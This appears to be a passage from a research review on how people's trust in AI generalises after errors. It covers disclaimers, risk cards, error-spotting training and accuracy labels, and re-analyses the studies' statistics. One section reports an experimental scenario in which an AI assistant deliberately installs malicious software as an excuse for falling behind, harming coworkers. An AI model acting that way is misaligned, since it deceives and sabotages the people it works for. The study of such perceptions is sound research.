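Longoni and colleagues point out that US agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so their algorithms are unlikely to be similar. Most people don't know that. Software is easy to copy, so two states might use the same program, though they wouldn't employ the same clerk. Someone with no other information can therefore reasonably infer more about Kentucky's algorithm from a failure of Arkansas's algorithm than about Kentucky's clerk from a failure by Arkansas's clerk.

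The gardener shows how much can depend on this. In the earlier case, with the same odds, she has just installed her app and can't yet tell whether it is good or poor. She estimates the app's accuracy on grown plants at 77.5%, a little above her own 75%. Then her neighbour finds that his app, which has a different name and logo, is bad at seedlings.

| What the gardener believes about the two apps | Her estimate of her own app on grown plants |
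|---|---|
| They have nothing in common | 77.5% |
| There is an even chance that they run on the same model | 74.6% |
| They run on the same model | 71.7% |

If there is a 50% chance that the apps share a model, she should stop following her own app on grown plants, even though she has seen no evidence about that app. If the apps are unrelated and hers is good, she will lose 20 points of accuracy on those plants. Her reasoning is sound, but she doesn't know who built each app.

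The experiment on contractors suggests that people consider whether systems use the same algorithm when they have that information, since the transference disappeared once participants learned that the algorithms differed. Generalizing from one system to another seems poorly suited to government software in particular. It may suit other markets better, because if many products run on a few models, a failure in one is evidence about the others.

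People have less reason to generalize so strongly from one system's failures to another when they know the two are separate. Participants on the gauge panels had reliability figures for each aid and still distrusted the perfect ones. Longoni's participants had only a description and a rating scale, with no gauges to watch and no time pressure, so they may have found it easier to apply what they had read.

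### When the failure is a moral one

The broadest generalization is from one AI to all AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested for this in two experiments in which participants read about an assistant at work. One group read that the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and that its coworkers suffered for it. The comparison group read that it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

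Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to behave badly, such as by doing something illegal against orders. In the first experiment, with 720 people, a chatbot's misconduct raised these ratings for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. The same act by a human assistant raised the ratings for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

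In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans barely changed (4.05 and 4.15).

Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard, but people may just know more about humans. Someone who has met thousands of people but used only two or three AIs can learn much more about AIs from one bad AI assistant than about humanity from one bad human assistant. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave badly, so the double standard is in how much their ratings changed.

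In all these ratings, participants judged an AI's character, not whether it would give correct answers. Doubts about character should spread differently from doubts about competence. Incompetence can be limited to one task, such as recognizing seedlings, but an adviser willing to deceive could do so on any task, including the ones it is best at. If the gardener learned that her app had mislabelled her lettuces on purpose, she would have good reason to doubt it on grown plants too, even if it had always identified them accurately.

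## General warnings that an AI can make mistakes

Popular chatbots display a fixed warning, such as "AI can make mistakes," at the bottom of the screen. The warning applies equally to every answer and doesn't specify which kinds of questions the AI answers badly, so users who take it seriously still don't know which kinds to watch for.

### What a user can do with a general warning

Suppose the gardener's app displays a warning that it can make mistakes. If she already knew that plant apps make mistakes, she can reasonably ignore it. She learns nothing new from it, and because good and poor apps display the same warning, it can't help her work out which kind she has. If she had thought the app infallible, she should lower her estimate of its accuracy, but she has no reason to lower it more for seedlings than for grown plants. She should keep following the app everywhere unless that estimate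 drops below her own accuracy of 75%.

The warning may make her overrule the app anyway. She then has no reason to overrule it on seedlings rather than grown plants, so her reliance falls equally for both, which always lowers her accuracy when the app is better than she is overall.

Checking an answer is different from overruling it. Suppose she owns a field guide that is always right, but she has time to look up only 80 of her 400 plants.

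| What she does with 80 plants | Accuracy over all 400 |
|---|---|
| Follows the app on them, as on the rest | 85% |
| Judges 80 random plants by eye | 83% |
| Looks up 80 random plants | 88% |
| Looks up the 80 seedlings | 96% |

A user who looks up plants at random catches about 12 of the app's 60 errors, compared with 44 if she looks up the seedlings. A general warning that leads her to check can therefore help somewhat, but most of the answers she checks will be right.

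A user may be able to see that an answer is wrong. If a plant identification app calls a sunflower in full bloom a weed, a gardener who has just read a general warning might look twice before pulling it up. She would then rely less on the app mainly when it was wrong, but only because of what she already knows about plants. We should expect general warnings to work better when people can spot the errors themselves.

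### Risk cards and trust in health advice

A more detailed warning might help users more. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults on the use of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, for health information. One group of 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" under a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with the name of a risk, a short explanation, an example conversation and the reason the AI's answer was inappropriate. In one example, a user mentions a partner and plans to start a family, and the AI gives advice for "you and your husband".

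The card readers were in four groups. Two groups read about risks of LLMs in general, and two read about risks of using them for health. In each pair, one group also read why the risks arise, for instance that LLMs generate text from probabilities and that users can't easily trace the text's sources.

Everyone then viewed the same five conversations, about pre-diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in LLMs for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows differences measured in standard deviations.

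| Comparison | Trust | Confidence in deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, against the generic line | −0.45 (p < .001) | −0.14 (p = .227) |
| Health cards, against general cards | −0.26 (p = .021) | +0.06 (p = .689) |
| Cards with causes, against cards without | −0.21 (p = .071) | −0.06 (p = .773) |

Average trust was 3.13 with the generic line and 2.73 with the cards. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen only the generic line would report more trust about 62% of the time. Trust was lower with the cards on all four parts of the questionnaire (each p < .001). People who saw the cards thought less of the AI's competence, honesty and goodwill, and they were less willing to depend on it, share personal information with it or follow its advice.

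Confidence in deciding when to use an LLM averaged 3.97 with the generic line and 3.85 with the cards. The effect of the cards is plausibly between a fall of 0.35 standard deviations and a rise of 0.07, so they almost certainly didn't make people noticeably more confident.

The experiment measured only attitudes. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, and the experiment did not compare how they responded to right and wrong advice. Confidence about when to use an LLM also does not show that someone decides well. Among people who saw only the generic warning, those who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about LLMs trusted LLMs most and were the most confident about when to use them.

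The cards brought the low scorers' trust closer to the high scorers', which Zhou and colleagues regard as a correction of excessive trust. That is plausible, but it assumes that the high scorers trusted the AI about the right amount, and the study didn't measure how accurate the AI was. Only people with high scores became more confident after reading the cards. This confidence result (p = .001) would remain significant after a correction for the ten or more such comparisons the researchers made, but the trust result (p = .033) would not.

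The study also had no group without a warning, so it shows that cards lower trust more than the generic line does, but not whether the generic line has any effect of its own.

The health cards were more specific than the general ones, but they described ways an answer can go wrong without giving the AI's accuracy on any kind of question. Users who want health advice can rely on the AI selectively only if they know which health questions it gets wrong. These participants were asked to consider only health questions, so a warning about health applied to every question they considered.

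Another set of ratings shows some signs of selectivity. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using an LLM and using a traditional search engine for each of five purposes. Compared with the generic line, the cards shifted preferences towards search for medical questions (by 0.29 standard deviations) and for help with living with an impairment (0.30). The shift was similar but not quite significant for therapeutic support (0.25, p = .055), and small for lifestyle advice (0.11) and companionship (0.07).

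People may have judged that false information matters less in a conversation about loneliness than in one about blood sugar. But the researchers did not test whether the shifts differed from one another, and the shifts' plausible ranges overlap widely. We also can't tell whether comfort fell more for purposes where the AI was less accurate, because we don't know its accuracy for each one.

It is equally hard to say how much the cards should have lowered trust, because the failures on them, like the mistakes the gardener's neighbour picked out, did not show how often an AI fails. One participant concluded that AI "can not be trusted". Many others wrote that people should verify important information, but they seldom said what they would verify or how.

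Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a question to an LLM leads to harm, because people can ask anything and the answers vary. This is a fair objection to a single figure for all health questions, but a weaker one for a narrow task, such as explaining a particular blood test, where researchers can score a sample of answers.

### Medical students who kept their diagnoses

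In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomized trial that included a group without a warning and measured behaviour. The 186 fourth-year medical students each read three clinical cases and chose between two diagnoses for each case. They then received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. For some students, the feedback came with a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All the students could then change their answers.

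The warning seems to have had no effect on reliance. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it (p = .84). These figures are switch fractions, the measure of reliance described at the start, because the AI always disagreed with the student's first answer.

The study's title claims more certainty than the data support. The plausible range for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The warning could have cut the switch fraction from 15.3% to about 8% or raised it to about 32%, and the trial might not have detected either change.

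Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The students gave it about half the weight that people gave to advice in an earlier meta-analysis. If this explanation is right, the same warning might have more effect on people who trust AI more, such as the low scorers in the health experiment. Many of the students probably also knew already that ChatGPT makes mistakes, in which case the warning gave them no reason to change their behaviour.

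The warning may have made some of the students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, though the difference was not quite significant (p = .059).

Even a large fall in switching would not have shown whether the students had become more selective, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. Neither diagnosis was clearly better, so the AI's advice was neither good nor bad. There were also no cases where the AI was strong and students could have relied on it too little.

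### Whether belief in true answers falls too

Research on false news shows how to make the measurement that these two studies lack. Some participants see a warning and others don't, and both groups judge true stories as well as false ones. If the warning lowers belief only in false stories, it has helped people tell them apart, but if belief in true stories falls too, at least part of the effect is general suspicion. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Martel and Rand (2023) found that warning labels reduce belief in misinformation, while van der Meer and colleagues (2023) found that exposure to warnings lowers trust in authentic news. Someone who measured only belief in false stories would count both effects as successes. Researchers running an AI experiment with this design would also need to label each question by region in advance.

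Nahar and colleagues applied the basic design to AI. They had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one true, one with a subtle falsehood and one with an obvious falsehood. In one set, the true answer said a colour was white, the subtle version changed it to "pale violet hue", and the obvious version changed it to neon green and added a claim about a secret kept by space agencies.

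In January 2024, 419 US adults each read 18 answers, six of each type, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of them saw every answer with a warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | .671 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | .026 |
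| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | .002 |

Although the warning was completely general, it lowered ratings of false answers without changing ratings of true ones. This is probably because participants could often see for themselves that something was wrong. The effect was larger for obvious falsehoods, which fits this explanation. Even with the warning, participants recognized only 32% of the subtly false answers as inaccurate, up from 25% without it.

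This is the best evidence here that a general warning need not spread distrust, but the conditions favoured that result. The researchers deliberately inserted falsehoods into two thirds of the answers, far more than a good AI would get wrong. Participants also had to judge the accuracy of every answer, which people using an AI for a task may not think to do, and they did not use the answers for anything. When they could react to each answer, the warning made them click "dislike" more often on false answers but did not affect how often they clicked "like" or "share".

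Later evidence on reliance itself is more mixed. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions with a control group on two tasks. On the task that used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, a disclaimer that stayed on screen was the only intervention that significantly improved appropriate reliance. It reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so people became better at telling good advice from bad.

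Of the other two interventions, one highlighted the parts of an answer the model was uncertain about, and one gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. On the LSAT questions, both made people keep more of their own correct answers. They also tended to make people reject more good advice, though that change was not significant. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if people became more suspicious of everything.

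On the second task, estimating numbers from images, no intervention improved appropriate reliance. The difference in results may again depend on whether people can spot errors. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a reader who slows down can find the flaw in a bad answer. Someone estimating a number from an image can only compare the AI's estimate with their own rough guess. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one success in six combinations of task and intervention could be partly luck.

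*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), describes the same experiment less favorably. It reports that the interventions reduced overreliance in at least some cases but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and that some participants became more confident after relying badly on the AI. That is a fair summary of the two tasks together, but it omits the disclaimer's success on the LSAT questions.

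### Whether doubt leads to checking

A warning that makes people doubt an AI could lead them to check its answers or to use it less. Blanchard and colleagues looked for evidence about this in research on AI *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false answers. They focused mainly on AI advisers that organizations provide, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They distinguish between *skepticism* (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (checking it against another source) and reliance. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking.

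By the review's classification, all 18 studies examine reliance, six also examine verification, and two also examine skepticism. None examines both skepticism and verification, so these studies can't show how often doubt leads people to check an answer. When reliance falls after a warning, researchers usually have to guess whether people checked the answer or just dismissed it.

The two possibilities have very different consequences when the advice is good. A gardener who looks up a correct answer loses some time but then follows it, while one who dismisses the answer doesn't benefit from it.

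In one of the reviewed experiments, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's trust in it, but specific falsehoods written by an AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. People can therefore trust an AI less without getting better at resisting its errors.

Of the interventions they reviewed, Blanchard and colleagues consider general warnings among the easiest for an organization to adopt but the weakest and least consistent in their effects. Cited sources had more reliable effects, probably because they make an answer easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues also think that warnings about specific kinds of cases look more promising (see "Naming the cases an AI gets wrong"). An organization's own marketing may weaken a general warning further, since advertising a chatbot as reliable encourages customers to assume that someone has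 already checked its answers.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), an exploratory survey of 115 people, also found no consistent link between disclaimers and wanting a second opinion. Participants saw 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot. Depending on the case, 50–89% said they would seek a second opinion when the advice had a disclaimer, and 41–89% when it didn't. The survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect, because the cases with and without them also differed in accuracy, symptoms and wording, and everyone saw the cases in the same order.

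### What users report about their own trust

Outside experiments, people learn from news stories, colleagues and their own use that chatbots make things up. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked people how this knowledge had affected them. Their online survey, with multiple-choice and open questions, ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Of the 192 participants, nearly all from Germany, Switzerland or Austria, 187 used LLMs. Most (82%) knew about hallucinations, and 68% reported encountering one.

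When asked about the effect on their trust, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant fall. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations do not cause blanket mistrust, and that users adjust their trust to the situation. The figures are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it, because they concern trust in LLMs generally. Someone who had stopped trusting ChatGPT only for citations could have reported a significant fall, as could someone who had stopped trusting it for everything. Some of those who reported no change probably never trusted it much, since one participant wrote of having been "very skeptical from the beginning".

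The survey itself lowered some people's trust by showing them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether. In both cases a single example affected trust in AI generally, but these are individual comments, and the effect may not have lasted beyond the survey.

Among participants, 38% said they always verified an LLM's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. People may overstate how carefully they check, since some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The two studies asked different groups different questions, but the gap is large enough to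 make the 38% doubtful. Records of what people looked up would be better evidence.

The habits participants reported suggest how people decide when to check an AI's answers if nobody has told them where it fails. A quarter said it depended on how serious a mistake would be. One trusted the answers completely when it was "ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when they had to be correct. Others checked when an answer looked strange or when they knew little about the subject.

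Checking the answers that matter most is sensible, but they are not necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong. A gardener who does this would check the app's advice on her prize roses, which is nearly always right, and accept its advice on a tray of cheap lettuce seedlings. She would avoid a few expensive mistakes but miss most of the app's errors.

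## Training users by having them look for the AI's errors

People who search for an AI's mistakes might learn more than people who only read a warning. In *To Err Is AI!*, a 2024 experiment, He and colleagues tested this with a *debugging* exercise, named after finding and fixing faults in code. They hoped it would teach users to reject bad advice and accept good advice. After the exercise, users rejected more good advice than before, though it is less clear that the exercise caused this.

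### Correcting the AI's highlights

The 234 participants read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's answer and ten highlighted words in the review. The colour of each highlight showed how strongly that word had pushed the AI towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Participants also had guidelines for spotting fakes, which tend to use more superlatives and mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation.

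The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each of two batches, but participants did not know this. They also never learned whether their answers in these batches were right, although they earned a small bonus for each correct final answer.

Between the batches, everyone saw the same eight extra reviews, and the AI's advice was right on four and wrong on four. A control group of 57 people judged them in the usual way, without feedback. The other 177 recoloured any highlights they thought were wrong and said whether the AI's advice was right. The screen then showed them the correct answer and the highlights they had missed.

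One group of trained participants saw the eight reviews in random order. A second group saw the AI's best cases first, and a third saw its worst cases first, so the third group began with four wrong recommendations in a row. The table shows the averages for the batches before and after training.

| | All trained groups: before | All trained groups: after | Worst cases first: before | Worst cases first: after |
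|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Final answers matching the AI's | 68% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| RAIR (accepted good advice when first wrong) | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| RSR (kept own answer when first right) | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

### Why this is worse than caution

The eight-point fall in RAIR means that participants rejected more good advice. RSR also fell slightly, to 61%, so they did not catch more of the bad advice. If training had simply made people more suspicious of all advice, RSR would have risen by about eight points, to 72%.

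Before training, users kept their own answer 62% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 64% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. After training, the figures were 70% and 61%, so they rejected good advice more often than bad.

That last comparison is unreliable because only two reviews in each batch came with wrong advice. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants first disagreed with the AI on nearly five reviews out of ten, and that the AI was right on about 3.5 of these and wrong on about 1.3. RSR therefore depends on little more than one review per person in each batch, so a fall of three points could easily be due to chance.

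By the same calculation, an eight-point fall in RAIR on 3.5 reviews means about 0.28 fewer correct answers per batch. That is roughly three of the four percentage points of accuracy that trained participants lost. The slight fall in RSR accounts for less than half a point. Participants' own first answers may also have become a little worse.

Scores on a trust questionnaire fell slightly after training, but not significantly. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that the training did no harm.

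### The order of good and bad examples

Participants who saw the AI's worst cases first had the largest fall in RAIR, from 43% to 29%. He and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression made these participants underestimate the AI, and advise designers of such training not to begin with the AI's weaknesses.

The worst-first group's starting point suggests that its larger drop in RAIR was due to chance. Before training, its members had done the same things as everyone else, yet their RAIR was already higher. Judging by the published averages, the other two trained groups started at about 36% and ended at about 30%. The worst-first group ended at 29%, so it fell further because it started higher. A group that starts high by luck will tend to fall back regardless of its training.

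Another result fits the idea of first impressions a little better. In the second batch, 14 of the 60 people who had seen the best cases first got more than 80% of the reviews right without simply copying the AI, compared with nine people in each of the other two trained groups. But 11 of the 57 people in the control group did too, and differences of this size often arise by chance. The researchers' formal comparisons found no significant effect of order.

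This experiment provides very little evidence for the advice to start with an AI's strengths, but the advice may still be sound. It takes little effort to follow, and a user who gives up after a few early errors never sees the AI's later successes.

### Did the training cause the fall?

The figures for the trained groups compare the same people before and after the exercise, so they include the effects of anything else that changed in between. Participants took 51 minutes on average to finish a study that the researchers had expected to take 30, and trained participants rated the exercise as mentally demanding. Tired people may stick with their first answer because reconsidering it takes effort.

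The paper gives no before-and-after reliance figures for the control group. It does compare all four groups, and finds no significant difference in how much reliance changed between batches or in how much people relied on the AI in the second batch. By the test we have been using, the experiment therefore does not establish that training lowered reliance.

The study also hasn't shown that training was harmless. Individual rates of switching to the AI's answer had a standard deviation of 22 points. If changes in switching varied by about as much, comparing the 177 trained participants with the 57 others would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points. Switching fell by only six points in the trained groups, so the comparison could have missed an effect of that size.

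The published before-and-after tests are also easy to misread. The paper marks the change in accuracy as significant at p = .998, which would normally mean no evidence of a change at all. The researchers had predicted an improvement, and this is what a one-sided test for improvement gives when results get worse. He and colleagues published the experiment after Bharos had reported it in his master's thesis in 2022, and the p-values in the thesis fit this reading, since they look like those of ordinary two-sided tests:

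| Change after training | p in the paper | p in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all trained groups | .998 | .004 |
| RAIR, all trained groups | .981 | .039 |
| RAIR, worst cases first | .995 | .010 |

The researchers were testing three hypotheses, so they required a p-value below .017. By that standard, the falls in accuracy and in the worst-first group's RAIR are significant, but the fall in RAIR across all trained groups is not. The fall in switching is not significant even at the usual threshold of .05 (p = .093 in the thesis). Accuracy very probably dropped between the batches, but it is much less certain that training lowered reliance or that lower reliance caused the drop.

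### Six in ten

After each batch of ten recommendations, participants estimated how many had been right. The true number was always eight. The control group's averages below are calculated from the published averages for the trained groups and for all participants.

| Group | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Training in random order | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Best cases first | 5.9 | 6.1 |
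| Worst cases first | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Participants thus underrated the AI before anyone showed them its errors. Training barely changed their estimates, which averaged 6.0 before and 5.9 after. A lower opinion of the AI's accuracy therefore can't explain much of the fall in reliance, unless people had come to doubt its advice in a way the question didn't capture.

The low starting estimates may come from how people judge an AI when nobody tells them how well it is doing. In three randomized experiments reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. In the hotel task, participants first agreed with the AI on about five reviews in ten and ended up agreeing on about seven. Someone who took agreement as a sign that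 the AI was right would estimate roughly six.

This rule of thumb is hardest on the people who most need help, because an accurate AI will often disagree with someone who is bad at the task, and that person will then think the AI is bad at it. The least accurate quarter of participants in the first batch guessed that the AI had been right on 4.7 reviews, while the most accurate quarter guessed 6.9. He and colleagues suggest that low estimates led the weaker participants to reject advice and so lose accuracy. Both explanations could be true, because people who reject good advice score worse and also agree with the AI less.

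Participants judged their own results much more accurately than the AI's. They estimated they had got 6.6 reviews right with the AI's help in the first batch and 6.4 in the second, close to the true average of 6.4. They therefore believed they were doing better than the AI, although following it on every review would have given them eight correct answers.

### Half wrong in training, a fifth wrong in use

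The AI was wrong on half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the others. He and colleagues chose the training rate because they wanted the exercise to develop a critical attitude in people without revealing the AI's real accuracy.

Participants had no way of knowing this, so some loss of reliance was reasonable. An AI that is right 80% of the time would get four or more of eight randomly chosen reviews wrong only about 6% of the time. Suppose a participant had thought the AI was right on 60% of reviews, and was as sure of this as if she had checked ten of its answers. After seeing it get four out of eight right, she should lower her estimate to 56%. If she thought her own accuracy was 58%, the exercise would have given her a sound reason to stop following the AI, even though it was in fact far more accurate than she was.

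This problem extends beyond this experiment. A lesson about an AI's failures has to show errors, and a good AI makes few, so errors will nearly always be more common in the lesson than in the AI's ordinary work.

Such a lesson can lower reliance everywhere even if it reveals the right pattern. In the gardener's case, 44 of the app's 60 errors and 36 of its 340 correct answers are on seedlings. Her neighbour prepares a lesson by picking some of the errors at random and some of the correct answers at random. If she takes the lesson as a fair sample, she will on average form these impressions:

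| Share of errors in the lesson | Apparent accuracy on grown plants | Apparent accuracy on seedlings |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (the app's true rate) | 95% | 45% |
| 50% | 77% | 13% |
| 67% | 63% | 7% |

In every version, she can see that the app is much worse at seedlings than at grown plants. But when half of the examples are errors, its accuracy on grown plants seems barely better than her own 75%, and when two thirds are errors, it seems clearly worse. She would then stop using the app for grown plants too, even though she had correctly learned where it was weak and reasoned properly from what she saw.

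She can undo the distortion if she knows both the app's true error rate and the share of errors in the lesson. The odds of an error in the lesson are too high by the same factor for every kind of plant:

inflation = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*e* / (1 − *e*)]

Here *s* is the share of errors in the lesson and *e* is the true share. If the AI is wrong in half the lesson's examples and its true error rate is 15%, the factor is about 5.7. After the lesson, the odds of an error on a grown plant look to her like 0.30 to 1. Dividing that by 5.7 gives 0.053 to 1, which matches the correct error rate of 5%. In the hotel experiment, the factor was four.

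Few users will do this arithmetic, so a teacher can instead state the app's accuracy on each kind of plant. Showing errors at their natural rate would also work, but it makes the lesson longer. A representative lesson with four errors from the hotel AI would need 20 reviews instead of eight, and participants already found eight hard work. Adding that "most of the AI's answers are right" would be better than saying nothing, but users would still have to guess how much better the AI was than the examples suggested.

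Later evidence suggests that people take the proportion of errors less literally than the gardener does here. In the 2026 diagram-tool experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids fell only slightly as people saw more errors. If people respond this weakly to the number of errors, oversampling will do less damage than the table implies. The hotel participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy also hardly changed after training, which is consistent with a weak response. But those estimates were about the batch they had just finished, so participants may have considered the eight training reviews separately.

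### No kind of review to avoid

The researchers taught participants that the AI's advice and highlights are sometimes wrong, but they didn't identify a particular kind of review on which it did badly (say, very short reviews or reviews of cheap hotels). Even a perfectly attentive participant therefore couldn't have learned to distrust the AI only on that kind of review, and the experiment can't show whether distrust spread from one kind to another.

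In the exercise, participants could instead improve their decisions by inspecting the highlights. On four of the eight training reviews, the highlights were informative, meaning that someone who compared them with the guidelines could easily work out the right answer. The other four had uninformative highlights. Each set contained two right recommendations and two wrong ones, so participants had to judge each case on its content and couldn't simply trust the AI whenever its highlights looked sensible.

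The feedback may not have helped them much with this. In the paper's example, a participant correctly said that the AI's advice was wrong, but the screen then listed five highlights that she had failed to correct, including those on "the" and "when". She could probably learn little from this for the next review, except that the highlights are unreliable. He and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the exercise may have made the highlights seem less plausible. Every later recommendation came with highlights, so doubts about them would affect both good and bad advice.

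The researchers also decided for themselves which colours were correct, by adjusting the AI's highlights to fit the guidelines. Bharos acknowledges in the thesis that obscure highlights could have misled the researchers too, and that some participants may have been guessing because the task was so hard.

Without a pattern to learn, the best policy was to follow the AI every time, since it was right on 80% of reviews, while participants' first answers were right on a little under 60%. A lesson that encouraged them to overrule it could help only if they became good at spotting individual errors. Searching for errors might still work on a task where the errors have a recognizable pattern.

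### Teaching how machine learning works

Another approach is to teach users about machine learning more broadly, which Chiang and Yin (2022) studied in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. In an earlier study, *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), they looked at reliance under *covariate shift*, which occurs when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. If the gardener's app was trained only on summer photographs, using it on pictures of the same plants under snow would be a covariate shift.

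Unlike the hotel participants, a user who understands this knows which kind of case to be careful with. If a model is accurate on familiar data and poor on unfamiliar data, literacy training should lower reliance on the model only for unfamiliar data. If reliance also fell for familiar data, that would be a global trust loss.

A lesson about how models learn need not show any errors, so it can avoid exaggerating how often they occur. But it may have the opposite of its intended effect. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, gave people four types of information about a machine-learning system, and all four increased their trust in its recommendations. They also found that skill in maths and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning for people who work with such recommendations.

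Users would still have to recognize which cases differ from the model's training data, and their own experience is a poor guide to that. The gardener may never have seen an orchid that appears in thousands of the app's training photographs, and frost may make the lettuce she has grown for years look unlike the lettuce in those photographs.

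## Naming the cases an AI gets wrong

If the app displayed "45% accurate on seedlings" with every seedling the gardener photographed, she would know which plants to judge by eye without having to recognize seedlings herself.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) use the term *behavior description* for a short statement of how accurate an AI is on a named kind of case. Their experiment is close to a direct test of whether doubt about one kind of case spreads to other kinds, because they decided in advance which cases the AI would handle badly and reported results for each kind.

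### Labels on the weak cases

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people online, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorted satellite images into ten categories, or identified ten species of bird. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's answer to each case. The rest saw the AI's answer and, for the kinds of case the AI was weak on, a label giving its accuracy on that kind.

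Each participant judged 30 cases in random order. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five cases in one weak group and one of the five in another.

| Task | Weak group, AI 40% accurate | Weak group, AI 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
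| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Both groups with an AI heard that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases (73%). Participants who saw the labels could infer from the overall figure that the AI did well elsewhere. They could not have calculated how well, though, because a third of the cases had labels of 40% or 20%, and the AI would have had to be right on 120% of the rest to be 90% accurate overall.

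### Reliance on the ordinary cases

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that people who saw the labels relied on the AI more for ordinary cases than people who saw its answers without labels. That would be the opposite of a general loss of trust. But most of their reported comparisons are with people who had no AI. The table gives the midpoint of each published 95% interval for these gains, in percentage points, with the interval in brackets.

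| Task | Ordinary cases: AI without labels | Ordinary cases: AI with labels | All cases: AI with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 13.5 (3 to 24) | 20.5 (10 to 31) | 14 (6 to 22) |
| Satellite images | 4.5 (0 to 9) | 5.5 (1 to 10) | Not significant |
| Birds | Significant | Significant | 8 (0 to 16) |

Accuracy on these 20 cases is a good stand-in for reliance on the AI. The AI made only one mistake, so a participant's accuracy can differ from her rate of agreement with the AI by at most five percentage points.

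For reviews, the labels seem to have added about seven points on ordinary cases, but the width of the published intervals suggests the true effect could be anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about 18. For satellite images, the apparent gain is one point, with a range from about −4 to 6. For birds, the paper explicitly states that the two AI groups did not differ significantly. It also reports no significant difference between them on the ordinary cases of the other tasks.

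The experiment is therefore better evidence that the labels did no serious harm than that they raised reliance. A large overall loss of trust should have shown up for reviews and satellite images. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in reliance. With about 22 people per group, the labels would have had to add about 14 points in the review task to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

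Over all 30 cases, people with labels were significantly more accurate than people without an AI in two tasks, but the paper reports no significant advantage over people who had the AI without labels in any task. Satellite images left little room for improvement, since people got about 90% right on their own.

People in the comparison group saw no labels, but they still saw the AI's errors, and some worked out the pattern. One participant in the bird task wrote that the AI was good at the main type of bird but "might get the sub class incorrect," which describes both weak groups. The experiment therefore compares people who read about the failures with people who may have discovered them on their own, and no group used an AI without weak cases.

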